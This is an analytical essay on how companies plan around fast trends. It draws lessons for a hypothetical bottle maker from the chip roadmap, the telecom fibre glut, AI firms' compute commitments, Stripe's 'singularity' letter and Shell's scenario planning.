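A long-range trend could guide near-term work here because companies rarely had to risk much money on its predictions for the distant future. They based their budgets on targets for the next few years and used later targets to choose research projects. Experts issued a new roadmap every two years, so they could usually correct a bad long-range target before anyone built a factory to meet it.

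It is hard to say how much of the progress the roadmap caused. Moore's law had already held for almost thirty years without one, and no roadmap could have made airliners double in speed every two years. It probably helped most by getting separate companies to finish, at the same time, parts that were useless without one another.

The roadmap ended in 2016. In February, domain-b's *Limit to smallness spells obit for Moore's law* (2016) reported that the next outlook would be the first not to assume that transistors would shrink about every two years. Intel did not take part in the final edition. According to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016), that edition predicted that further shrinking would stop making economic sense after 2021. HPCwire noted that the edition also said Moore's law would continue by other means and criticized the media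 for announcing its death. Both positions were possible because the meaning of the law had changed repeatedly, as IEEE Spectrum points out.

Chipmakers have kept fitting more transistors on a chip since 2021, partly by changing the transistor's shape. Even if the final roadmap had been exactly right, companies that relied on it would have had five years' warning that the old trend was ending.

### Internet traffic and the fibre glut

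Telecom companies had much less warning. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce wrote in a report on the digital economy that Internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days", which would be almost thirteenfold growth in a year. The same year, Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, found in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was doubling only about once a year.

Odlyzko wrote in *Internet growth* that traffic had grown at the faster rate during a short spurt in 1995 and 1996, then gone back to doubling yearly. Executives at UUNET, the Internet business of the telecom company WorldCom, continued to cite the faster rate. In a 2010 message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko explained that they had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, but the press and the public thought they meant traffic on the whole Internet.

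Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. A popular version of the claim was that traffic doubled every three months, or grew sixteenfold a year. Odlyzko calculated that six years of this would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million. By the end of 2000, each of the world's Internet users would have had to use about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

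Telecom companies and their investors believed the claim anyway. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the US supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. If that had been right, almost any cable would have made money. At the FCC's *En Banc Hearing* (2002), the fund manager Rob Gensler recalled that telecom companies had received over 30% of the new money in high-yield funds, which lend to riskier businesses. Their US capital spending had risen from about 20% of revenue to the high 30s. The Dallas Fed estimates that they laid about 39 million miles of fibre-optic cable, worth $90 billion, between 1997 and 2001, and found it difficult to cut back once digging had begun.

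They made a second mistake by applying the Internet's supposed growth to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the Internet used only about a tenth of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Demand over the next four years can be worked out from the actual growth rates:

| Use of the network | Bandwidth at the end of 1997 | Growth per year | Bandwidth four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
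| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold. Over the same period, companies increased their miles of fibre fivefold, and new equipment let each fibre carry a hundred times as much, so potential capacity grew 500-fold. If Internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold and even that capacity would have been far too little, so the companies' plans were reasonable if the forecast was right.

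The price of leasing long-distance capacity fell by an average of 70% in two years, according to TeleGeography research cited by Light Reading. The price of a line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in early 2000 to $200,000. Laser Focus World reported TeleGeography's estimate that only a tenth of fibres carried any traffic, and that those fibres used only a tenth of their channels.

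Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that nearly 500,000 people in the industry had lost their jobs and that about $2 trillion of market value had disappeared in two years. *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (Powell, 2002) put the industry's debt at about $1 trillion, much of which it would never repay. Companies had borrowed to build nearly identical networks, then cut their prices to win each other's customers. Traffic was still growing remarkably fast, but the growth no longer brought in much more money.

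The forecast was self-fulfilling for capacity, because telecom companies could build as much as investors would pay for. Odlyzko told the mailing list that the new capacity made the traffic figures look more believable. But customers decided how much traffic there would be, and they didn't need thirteen times as much every year, so the fibre built in response to the predicted shortage prevented it.

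A false growth rate was only one cause of the boom and bust. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that they can be understood only together with changes in technology and regulation. Some companies also committed fraud, though Powell thought that many had done so to hide existing losses.

Companies that expected enormous growth in Internet traffic were right that it would grow. Capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand, so demand had to double about seven times to catch up. That would take less than two years if demand doubled every 100 days, and seven years if it doubled annually. An unpaid debt of $100 million at 10% interest would grow to about $120 million in the first case and $195 million in the second. Cable also loses value while it sits unused. Odlyzko wrote in 2023 that he believed much of the fibre from around 2000 had never been used,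 because better fibre came on the market, though some companies had run the new fibre through the old conduits.

### What separated the two cases

Four conditions help to explain why the same habit of planning around a fast trend worked for chipmakers and ruined telecom companies:

| Condition | Chip roadmap | Telecom boom |
|---|---|---|
| A measured quantity | Competitors could buy a chip and examine it | Most Internet companies kept their traffic figures private |
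| Frequent correction | Experts revised the targets every two years | People who knew the figure was wrong mostly kept quiet |
| Shared targets | Suppliers prepared different parts of the same product | Rivals built similar networks for the same customers |
| Debt that can survive a delay | Companies could keep selling old chips if the next one was late | Interest fell due before the traffic arrived |

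Telecom companies also shared a forecast, but their targets differed from those of chipmakers. A chipmaker benefited when its lens supplier met its target, because each needed the other's product, whereas a telecom company lost money when a rival finished another cable between Los Angeles and New York. A shared forecast helps coordinate companies whose products work together, but it can lead competitors to build the same thing several times over.

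The false claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days persisted partly because it was useful. Odlyzko found that experienced network engineers were convinced by the late 1990s that it was wrong. Some stayed silent out of loyalty to colleagues, and the claim also helped people win internal budget fights. At the end of 2000, AT&T's Internet division was telling customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year. At a meeting, Odlyzko convinced its managers that traffic was roughly doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was quadrupling, so the company was gaining market share, but many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. They had been able to ask head office for more money when AT&T appeared to be falling behind.

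### Buying computing power for AI

AI companies now commit far more money to computing than telecom companies spent on fibre. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI in November and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Using a broader definition, Anthropic told US regulators it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. It expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

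Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI has made no public filing of its own, so outsiders cannot compare its commitments with its revenue in the same way.

In his February interview with Patel, Dario Amodei was cautious about buying computing power partly because of timing. He said a company that had bought for a "country of geniuses" in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if it came in mid-2028 instead. So would a company that had bought for tenfold growth in a year but grew only fivefold.

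Amodei gave a simplified example that shows why. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half of it for research and half to serve customers, and earns $150 billion from them. Its profit is $50 billion. Now suppose it signed the contracts in advance and its revenue arrives a year late:

| Growth it had expected that year | Revenue if growth is a year late | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $75 billion | $25 billion |
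| Threefold | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Tenfold | $15 billion | $85 billion |

The faster a company expects to grow, the more it loses by being a year early. A one-year delay would be a nuisance to a bottle maker growing by 3% a year, but it could destroy an AI company.

Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than tenfold a year. That pace would have taken it from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to about $68 billion by the end of October, and the actual figure was $81 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company scrambled to sign contracts with SpaceX, Google and others to meet demand. Those contracts leave it more exposed to having bought too much compute if demand falls short.

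Anthropic's computing commitments through the end of 2030 average about $108 billion a year. If revenue has to be one and a half times the cost of computing, as in Amodei's example, Anthropic needs about $160 billion a year, twice what it was earning in October. It could reach that within a few months at its recent rate of growth. If growth stopped now, its average computing bill would exceed its revenue.

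AI companies are measured better than telecom companies were in 1998. Anthropic has to publish its revenue because it plans to sell shares to the public, and independent groups test what its models can do. There is also much better evidence that customers want the product. Telecom companies left most of their fibre unused, whereas Anthropic ran out of capacity. But a shortage now does not guarantee demand later. Internet companies also ran short of capacity in 1997, and Odlyzko thinks the shortage partly caused that year's slowdown in traffic.

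Companies cannot change a signed contract as easily as forecasters revise their dates for AI, which they do every few months. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, so Anthropic must generally pay whether or not it uses the computing power, unless the supplier seriously breaks the agreement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's payments run to 2045. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. Odlyzko saw a similar problem with undersea cables, which companies sold on 25-year contracts. With traffic doubling every year, a customer would need almost ten times as much capacity after three years, and the original line would hardly be worth keeping.

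AI companies share targets with both their suppliers and their rivals. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. Makers of chips, memory and power equipment need a schedule like this, and if enough of them trust it, they may make it come true. More computing power also helps produce better AI, so a forecast of AI progress can be self-fulfilling in a way that a forecast of Internet traffic could not be. But AI companies also sell similar products to the same customers, and they could undercut one another's prices as telecom companies did.

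The AI industry has a lot of control over how good its models become, but much less over how quickly a bottle maker reorganises its purchasing department to use them. The forecast of AI's abilities therefore resembles Moore's law, while the forecast of AI revenue resembles the telecom companies' forecast of traffic.

Debt is the hardest condition to judge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and a net loss of $23.29 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Revenue easily covered this, so most of the loss came from other costs and is weak evidence that Anthropic has bought too much computing power. The danger is in later payments, including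 an estimated $150–175 billion that the company did not count in its total commitments. Whether Anthropic could survive a year's delay depends on how much cash it has and whether investors would still give it more. Investors stopped lending to telecom companies just when delays made borrowing necessary.

### When a forecast is also a sales pitch

A forecast is also a sales pitch when the company making it benefits from people believing it, whether or not it comes true. Crowe's forecast of scarce fibre made Level 3's network look more valuable. A prediction of powerful AI can likewise attract investors and staff to an AI company, and persuade customers to sign up for fear of falling behind.

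An AI executive's sales pitch can still be true, so the board should ask how likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false, rather than assume the opposite. Suppose the board thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will transform manufacturing by 2029. The head of an AI company would almost certainly predict this if it were coming (say, 95% of the time), but would probably also predict it if it weren't (80%). His prediction should raise the board's estimate only to 34%. Hearing it from five executives would add little more if they all have the same incentives.

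A statement that could hurt the speaker deserves more weight. Suppose the board thinks there is a 30% chance that AI revenue will arrive late, and that an AI executive would admit this 40% of the time if it were true but only 10% of the time if it weren't. His admission should raise the estimate to 63%. Amodei's warning could partly hurt him, since it gives investors a reason to worry about his company. But he gave it while explaining why Anthropic was buying less computing power than some competitors, and said some of them seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". This made Anthropic look careful, so the board should raise its estimate by less than it would if the warning could only hurt him.

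A company's purchases are usually better evidence of its beliefs than what its chief executive says on a podcast. Amodei expected very powerful AI soon, but he bought an amount of computing power suited to slower revenue growth. A bottle maker that wants to know when customers will pay for AI should give more weight to the purchases than to the statements. But spending can show only that a company sincerely believes a forecast. Telecom companies spent $90 billion on fibre because they believed a forecast that was wrong.

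The board can also check exactly what someone has measured. UUNET's executives were talking about capacity on one network, but listeners took them to mean traffic on all networks. An AI company might report tenfold growth in its revenue, its users or the amount of text its models produce, but none of these figures would show that its customers' profits had grown. The bottle maker needs to be equally careful with reassuring forecasts, because a company that sells glass furnaces has a strong interest in predicting that people will always want glass.

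Odlyzko's arithmetic also applies to AI. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold every year from $81 billion, it would reach $81 trillion in October 2029, well over half of what the world now produces in a year. Growth at that rate must slow within about three years unless the world economy becomes vastly larger. The calculation cannot show whether the slowdown will come in 2027 or 2029, which a company that has already signed its contracts needs to know.

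## Stripe's decision to operate as if the singularity had begun

Stripe decided to treat 1 January as the start of the singularity. Its founders, Patrick and John Collison, and its president of technology and business, Will Gaybrick, said so in a letter to investors on 19 August 2026, which explained why they were buying OpenRouter, their largest acquisition so far. Because the date had already passed, Stripe didn't have to worry about acting too early, as a company planning around a future date would. This planning assumption can't prove false, but it can still rest on weak evidence or lead to bad decisions.

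### From a guess to a policy

Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, had been trying out the idea in public for six months. In February he told the technology show TBPN that there was "at least a reasonable chance" people would look back on early 2026 as the singularity's first quarter, according to CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*. In April he opened the company's annual conference by saying it was "day 119 of the singularity", then admitted he was being "a bit tongue in cheek", "but only a bit", according to Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*. By August the idea was company policy, although the evidence was still mainly that there were more new businesses and they were doing better.

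In the letter, Stripe distanced itself from "millenarian forecasts", which predict that the present world will soon end or give way to a perfect one. Its leaders said they were responding only to the rise in new firms and similar trends, and that nobody could know exactly what AI would do. Collison had gone further in April, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. Gross, an investor who now works on Meta's computing strategy, wondered whether a singularity would push prices up or down. Collison replied that "we don't even know what the sign bit is going to be", meaning that nobody knew which direction prices would go.

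The letter does include some grand speculation. In it, Stripe invited investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size, which would take 78 years to reach at 3% growth and 24 years at 10%. According to the letter, the world would be 80% of the way there if GDP per person everywhere matched Ireland's, at around $100,000. The multiplication is right, but MBI Deep Dives points out that multinationals inflate Irish GDP by moving patents and other assets there. Not every country can raise its GDP by having foreign companies book their profits there.

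In the letter, Stripe used the new era to explain its decisions to buy OpenRouter, build payment systems for AI agents, and remain a private company. These decisions don't depend on the economy reaching a quadrillion dollars.

### How good the evidence was

Stripe gave Kahn the first three figures below. The rest come from Stripe's letter and cover the first half of 2026. Atlas is a Stripe service that helps people set up Delaware corporations.

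| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| New sign-ups | Up 50%, the biggest jump ever |
| Companies incorporated through Atlas | More than doubled |
| Median new customer's revenue at the same stage | Up 50% |
| New platforms starting to use Stripe | More than doubled |
| Stripe's billing product | Up 71% |
| Active loans to businesses | Up 49%, to more than 100,000 |
| Free cash flow | Up 43% |
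| Net revenue | Up 41% |

Any of these numbers could rise because the economy is producing more successful businesses or because more of the successful ones choose Stripe. Gross told Collison on stage that Stripe's customers had selected themselves into "an elite level of AI adopters", and the letter contains a similar admission.

For Atlas, we can roughly estimate how much each cause contributed. Collison (2025), in *Atlas Year*, put its share of new Delaware C corporations, the usual legal form for start-ups, at more than 20%. By August 2026, Stripe claimed that Atlas accounted for over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations. If these figures measure the same thing, and Atlas's share rose from 20% to 25% while its own total doubled, then total Delaware incorporations rose by 60%. Most of Atlas's growth would have come from a larger market, and the rest from a larger share of it.

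Data from outside Stripe also show a boom in new businesses. Marginal Revolution (2026) reported that Americans formed 2.9 million businesses in the first five months of the year, the strongest start on record. In *The age of the solopreneur*, Stripe economists Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) checked whether fraud could explain the rise in business applications. A government loan scheme in 2020 encouraged people to register businesses they never meant to run, but no comparable scheme exists now. Registrations have also risen by roughly 80% in France and 70% in Finland since 2017.

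The same research undermines 1 January as a starting point. US business applications began to speed up in late 2024, and Stripe had already called the businesses that joined in 2025 the best-performing group in its history. The change had therefore begun more than a year earlier, and it consisted mostly of people working for themselves, since applications from businesses likely to hire workers stayed fairly stable. The date would mislead anyone who took it to mark a real event, but it does no harm to a planning assumption, because Stripe would presumably have made the same decisions if it had chosen October 2025.

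New firms also matter much less if they have no customers. Tedeschi and colleagues found that businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30% more likely to reach $1 million in revenue within a year than those that joined in 2023. But according to Plushcap's summary of Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, the median revenue of start-ups with one founder fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19%. The ratio of top-tenth to median revenue therefore grew by about 55%. Kahn's figure for the median newcomer in 2026 covers all businesses, so we can't tell from it whether the typical solo founder has recovered.

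Stripe had good reason to believe that more businesses were starting and that the best of them were growing unusually fast, but much less reason to believe that the typical founder was thriving. It could also learn very little from its own data about firms that never use Stripe.

### What the critics said

FT Alphaville, the Financial Times blog that published *The Silicon God Delusion*, objected that Stripe had not defined the singularity, and said that if Stripe were a listed company, investors might have asked its chief executive what he meant. It also noted that AI's effects on national productivity and employment were barely visible, and asked whether Stripe was seeing the start of "an epidemic of startups without customers". The million-dollar figures are evidence against this, though the fall in solo founders' median revenue gives it some support.

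Part of the letter is also circular because it doesn't define the singularity. Stripe inferred the singularity from the rise in new firms, then told investors that the singularity "appears to be accelerating our core business". Serving new firms is a large part of that business, so Stripe was in effect saying that more new firms had brought it more customers.

MBI Deep Dives, citing the AI researcher François Chollet, noted that the word "singularity" hardly makes sense if taken literally. It found the claim presumptuous even if the word is taken loosely, because it would expect a singularity to bring real GDP growth of at least 5%, and the US Congressional Budget Office forecasts less than 2% for years to come.

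This is a fair objection to the claim that the whole economy has entered a singularity, though the budget office's number is itself a forecast. It is a weaker objection to Stripe's plans, because a boom could transform Stripe without noticeably raising GDP. Payments through Stripe grew by about $480 billion in 2025. Even if all of that increase had been new output, it would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to world economic growth. Some of it was actually spending that moved from shops or other payment companies.

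MBI Deep Dives also suspected a motive, arguing that Stripe needs to distance itself from its slower-growing rival Adyen. Stripe's leaders had another reason to be enthusiastic in the letter, because they were defending a purchase that they would pay for mostly in shares. They told investors that Stripe's share price had risen 31% a year for a decade, compared with 14% for the S&P 500. But Stripe's price comes from occasional private deals, so nobody can see how it would move on a day when markets fall. These motives are a good reason to discount the word "singularity", but a weaker reason to doubt the revenue figures.

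### Testing the three decisions

We can test whether Stripe's reasoning depended on the assumption that the singularity had begun by replacing that assumption with a more modest one, "AI companies are our fastest-growing customers", and asking whether each decision would still have been sound.

Stripe pursued part of its strategy before its leaders decided to treat 2026 as the start of a new era, so that decision cannot explain its earlier acquisitions. Payments Dive's list of these includes Bridge, which handles digital currencies tied to ordinary money and which Stripe bought for a reported $1.1 billion in October 2024, and the digital-wallet company Privy, which it bought in 2025.

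The reasons for wanting OpenRouter easily pass the test. It offers more than 400 AI models and sends each request to a suitable one based on price, speed and reliability. Stripe announced the deal without mentioning a singularity. *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (Axios, 2026) attributed demand for the service to companies trying to control their AI spending, which they would still want to do if AI stopped improving. OpenRouter was also already a Stripe customer, according to The Paypers (2026), so Stripe knew something about the business.

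The price is harder to justify, though it may have risen roughly in line with use of OpenRouter. Reports put it between $7 billion and somewhat above $8 billion. Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) notes that investors had valued the company at $1.3 billion a few months before. Stripe told investors that the amount of text passing through OpenRouter had been growing 9% a week. At that rate, it would increase sixfold in about 21 weeks.

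But Stripe was paying for future profit. Suppose it wants to earn 10% a year on $8 billion, or $800 million, and suppose OpenRouter was making $40 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Profit would have to grow twentyfold:

| Growth in OpenRouter's profit | Time until it earns $800 million a year |
|---|---|
| 9% a week | 8 months |
| Tenfold a year | 16 months |
| Twofold a year | 4.3 years |
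| 20% a year | 16 years |

AI companies could be Stripe's fastest-growing customers in every row of this table, including the last. So the modest statement justifies buying OpenRouter at some price, but not at $8 billion. To pay that much, Stripe has to believe that very fast growth will last at least a few more years and that profit will keep up with use. The second belief is doubtful because, according to Semafor, choosing between models could become a cheap, interchangeable service. Stripe might then earn its return by selling other products to OpenRouter's customers.

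This claim is stronger than the one we started with but still much weaker than the claim that a singularity has begun, since AI use could multiply for several years without machines improving themselves or anyone's models of the world failing. Stripe also limited the damage if it is wrong. The price was small compared with Stripe's value, and because Stripe paid mostly in shares, OpenRouter's former owners will bear part of any loss. The deal closed on 10 November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

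**Payments for AI agents.** Stripe's work on agents depends on a forecast that software will start buying things. This is separate from any forecast of how fast AI companies will grow, because an AI company that sells subscriptions to people doesn't need a new kind of payment system, however fast it grows. By April, Stripe had launched several products based on the forecast about software, including a standard way for websites to request payment from agents and a wallet that lets agents spend with their owner's approval.

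Most of these products would be useful even if agents spread slowly. At the April conference Kevin Miller, who runs Stripe's payments business, described a range of possibilities, from agents that only suggest products, to agents that pay for something a person has chosen, to agents that both choose and buy. He said Stripe did not know when or how customers' behaviour would change, and had built for the whole range so that merchants "shouldn't have to bet on that". This approach is sensible, and it doesn't depend on predicting when the change will happen.

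Gaybrick made a much bolder forecast to the same audience, telling them to prepare for a near future in which agents are responsible for most internet transactions. Stripe has also helped to develop Tempo, a digital ledger designed for agents' payments. If TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026) summarizes the February interview correctly, John Collison thought agents would need between millions and billions of transactions a second. One million a second would be about ten a day for every person alive, which is plausible if agents pay for small pieces of data. A billion a second would be about ten thousand a day per person. Building for the top of that range comes closer to needing a real singularity than anything else Stripe has described, because no present trend in sign-ups or revenue points to that volume.

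Stripe's leaders wrote in the letter that they are keeping the company private because the world is becoming harder to predict and a private company can choose its direction more freely. Bryan Bergin, an analyst quoted by Payments Dive, agreed that a company without quarterly reports has more freedom to make acquisitions that pay off slowly. The growth of AI customers is not a reason to list shares or to avoid listing them.

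Unpredictability can also be a reason to go public, because a listed company can raise money quickly after a bad surprise. Anthropic expects AI to change at least as fast as Stripe expects, and it is preparing to list, probably because it needs enormous sums for computing, whereas Stripe's payments business already produces cash. In January, seven months before the letter, John Collison had said that Stripe was "still not in any rush" to list. Staying private was reasonable even without the singularity, and Stripe can go public later much more easily than a listed company can go private.

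### Planning around a trend that has already begun

Stripe's assumption has a large practical advantage over a forecast of superhuman AI in 2029 because Stripe's managers can check it every month against how many businesses have signed up and how much those businesses earn. If the boom fades, they will know within a quarter or two, while a company waiting for 2029 might run out of money before it learns anything useful.

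But a present trend helps to justify an investment only if the trend lasts until the investment pays off, and expecting it to last is also a forecast. When Stripe wrote to investors, the sharp rise it had noticed in January was less than eight months old. A wallet for agents may take months to pay off, and OpenRouter could easily take years.

Stripe has overestimated a real trend before. The number of businesses launching on Stripe jumped at the start of the pandemic and, as Collison told the April conference, never returned to its old level. Stripe's leaders were right that the change would last, but they hired for more growth than it brought. In November 2022 the company laid off about 14% of its staff, and Collison told employees that its leaders had been much too optimistic about how fast the internet economy would grow in the near term.

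Calling the trend a singularity makes that mistake easier to repeat. A manager who knows that sign-ups are up 50% can estimate how many more support staff to hire and when to stop hiring. The claim that the singularity has begun sets no such limit, so people can use it to justify almost any project with AI in its name. Stripe's leaders made better decisions when they had a specific reason, such as customers who wanted to spend less on AI.

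The bottle maker has no comparable trend in its own accounts. A surge in one-person software firms does little to increase demand for bottles, so if the board adopted Stripe's assumption, it would be planning around another company's customers. It could instead copy Stripe's method by looking for a change in the trend of its own orders, energy costs or rivals' prices. Whatever Stripe had decided about 1 January, the bottle maker would have a reason to change its furnace schedule if breweries suddenly began placing smaller orders at shorter notice.

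## How to plan without relying on a date

In the early 1970s the oil company Shell had a problem much like the bottle maker's. Its planners were sure that oil would soon become much more expensive, but they didn't know when, and its managers wanted to keep adding refineries and tankers that would take years to pay for themselves. The planners used scenario planning, in which managers work out what they would do in several possible futures without deciding which one is coming.

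Two other methods work without a date. Robust decision making tests a plan against a very large number of possible futures to find where it fails. Signposts are measurable events, chosen in advance, that trigger a change of plan.

### Scenario planning at Shell

From 1965 Shell used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Studies that looked further ahead found instead that spare oil capacity would soon run out and that sellers would then control the market.

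In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) described how Shell changed its planning methods. As head of planning at Shell's French company, he began with two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's oil policy, and combined them into four scenarios. Each pointed to a different and fairly obvious strategy, so managers were no better able to choose one. Shell's first scenarios for the whole group had the same fault.

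The planners then separated what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can predict trouble at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about a week later.

The planners looked for what was bound to happen to oil by asking what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would eventually start to shrink, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil, but it would earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would reduce the value of the rest. No country had both ample reserves and a use for all the money they could bring in. Because demand for imported oil was also growing fast, a large price rise was nearly certain. The planners still didn't know when it would happen, how large it would be or how governments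 would react.

In September 1972, Shell's planners showed top managers six scenarios. Three began with a disruption to oil supplies in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate prices. The other three described ways of avoiding it, so that managers could see what their existing plans took for granted. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers happy to pump as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

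By 1973 Shell's planners considered the disruption certain and asked what it would cost to be wrong about the date. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came 5 years late, the typical time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, or 15 years late, the typical time needed to pay it off. Shell could then estimate its regret, meaning what it would lose by preparing too early.

The bottle maker could use the same method. If it prepares for cheaper packaging in 2029, it should also calculate what the preparations will have cost if the packaging doesn't arrive until 2034 or 2044. It doesn't need an accurate date to justify a precaution that it would regret only slightly in either case.

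### How much the scenarios helped Shell

The planners correctly predicted an oil shock, but they expected it in 1975 and it came in the autumn of 1973. A board preparing for a singularity should also expect to be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

strategy+business credits Shell's scenario team with alerting its directors to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse in oil prices and the fall of the Soviet Union. Wack's own account is more modest. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard, and it took the embargo itself to convince the last doubters. He had every reason to claim more, so this is probably accurate.

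Wack thought the scenarios helped most after the 1973 oil shock, because managers from Finland to New Zealand already understood what was happening and could respond without instructions from head office. This is plausible, but Shell was already less centralised than its rivals and might have adapted quickly anyway. Nobody can know how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and companies rarely publish scenarios that didn't help them.

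*Ghost in a Shell*, a historical study, argues that Shell's scenarios were both a management technique and part of a strategy that partly changed views on the future of global oil. Wack says that Shell presented its findings to the governments of the main consuming countries. A company's published scenarios, like its forecasts, can therefore be a sales pitch.

Shell's experience is reasonable evidence that scenarios can prepare managers for an event whose date they don't know, but weak evidence that companies using scenarios earn more.

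### Testing a plan until it fails

Shell's managers could discuss six scenarios, which Wack later thought was far too many, but a computer can test a plan in thousands. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems such as climate policy, where experts can't agree on the probabilities. The method has five steps:

1. Write down the plan, the things the planner cannot control, and what would count as failure.
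2. Calculate how the plan does in many combinations of those things.
3. Find out what the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.
5. Compare the cost of the change with the losses it prevents.

Suppose the bottle maker's new plant costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year before paying for energy, which costs $6 million at today's prices. The plant will run for 15 years unless cheaper packaging closes it first. Ignoring interest, the board decides that the plan fails if it loses more than $20 million. It tests every closing date from year 3 to year 15, with energy costs that stay the same, rise by half or double. That makes 39 futures, and the plan fails in 15 of them:

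| Energy cost | Income after energy | The plan fails if the plant closes after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $14 million a year | 5 years or less |
| Up by half | $11 million a year | 7 years or less |
| Doubled | $8 million a year | 9 years or less |

The plan fails only in futures where the plant closes early, and expensive energy makes the problem worse. The board could ask breweries to guarantee eight years of payments, whether or not they still want the bottles, in return for a discount worth $1 million a year. It could also fix its energy bill at $7 million a year. The plant would then earn $12 million a year for at least eight years, so the company would lose at most $4 million in any of the 39 futures. In the best future it would make $80 million, compared with $110 million under the original plan.

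Testing the revised plan in more futures shows that if a slump bankrupted the breweries after three years, their guarantees would be worthless and the company would lose at least $64 million. To reduce that risk, the company could get guarantees from several kinds of customer or build a smaller plant.

The board chose which 39 futures to test and hasn't said how likely each one is, so failing in 15 of them does not mean a 38% chance of failure. The board considers probabilities only at the end. The revised plan earns $30 million less if the plant runs for 15 years at today's energy prices, but saves $54 million if the plant closes after three. If those were the only possibilities, the revised plan would have the higher expected value when the probability of early closure was above about 36%. The directors then have to agree only on whether early closure is more or less likely than that.

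The method can test only the futures that someone thinks to include. A board that varied energy prices and interest rates but never considered a substitute for glass could test a million futures and still approve a bad plan.

### Choosing signposts

A company with plans for several futures needs to know when to switch between them. For each signpost, it should write down a measurement, the level that will trigger action, and what that action will be. It has to do this in advance, because managers who like the present plan can explain away almost any figure once they have seen it.

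A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a new kind of packaging takes three years to spread after the first big order, and the bottle maker needs one year to renegotiate its contracts. The first order is then a good signpost, but the closure of a rival's plant would come too late.

The measurement also has to differ clearly between the futures it is meant to distinguish. In *How AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) charted US GDP in January 2030 without AI and in the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. GDP would be $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion if AI's effect is modest, $36.34 trillion if it is substantial and $44.44 trillion if it is extreme. After four years, GDP in the modest scenario is only 1.6% higher than without AI, a difference that an ordinary recession could hide. GDP is therefore a good indicator of an extreme transformation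 but nearly useless for detecting a modest one. Employment among cognitive workers would also reveal the extreme scenario, in which nearly one in five of them are unemployed by 2030.

### Four levels of uncertainty

Which method suits a decision depends on how much the planner knows. In *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a 1997 article in Harvard Business Review, the consultants Hugh Courtney, Jane Kirkland and Patrick Viguerie distinguished four levels. The examples and the methods in this table apply their levels to the bottle maker:

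| Level | What the planner knows | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A clear enough future | One forecast is accurate enough | Furnace repairs next spring | An ordinary budget |
| 2. Alternate futures | The outcome will be one of a few | A brewery renews its contract or doesn't | A threshold probability |
| 3. A range of futures | The limits of the range, but no natural list of outcomes | What AI can do in the purchasing department in 2029 | Scenarios, robust decision making and signposts |
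| 4. True ambiguity | Not even which variables matter | What people will buy once superhuman machines run the economy | Choices that are easy to reverse |

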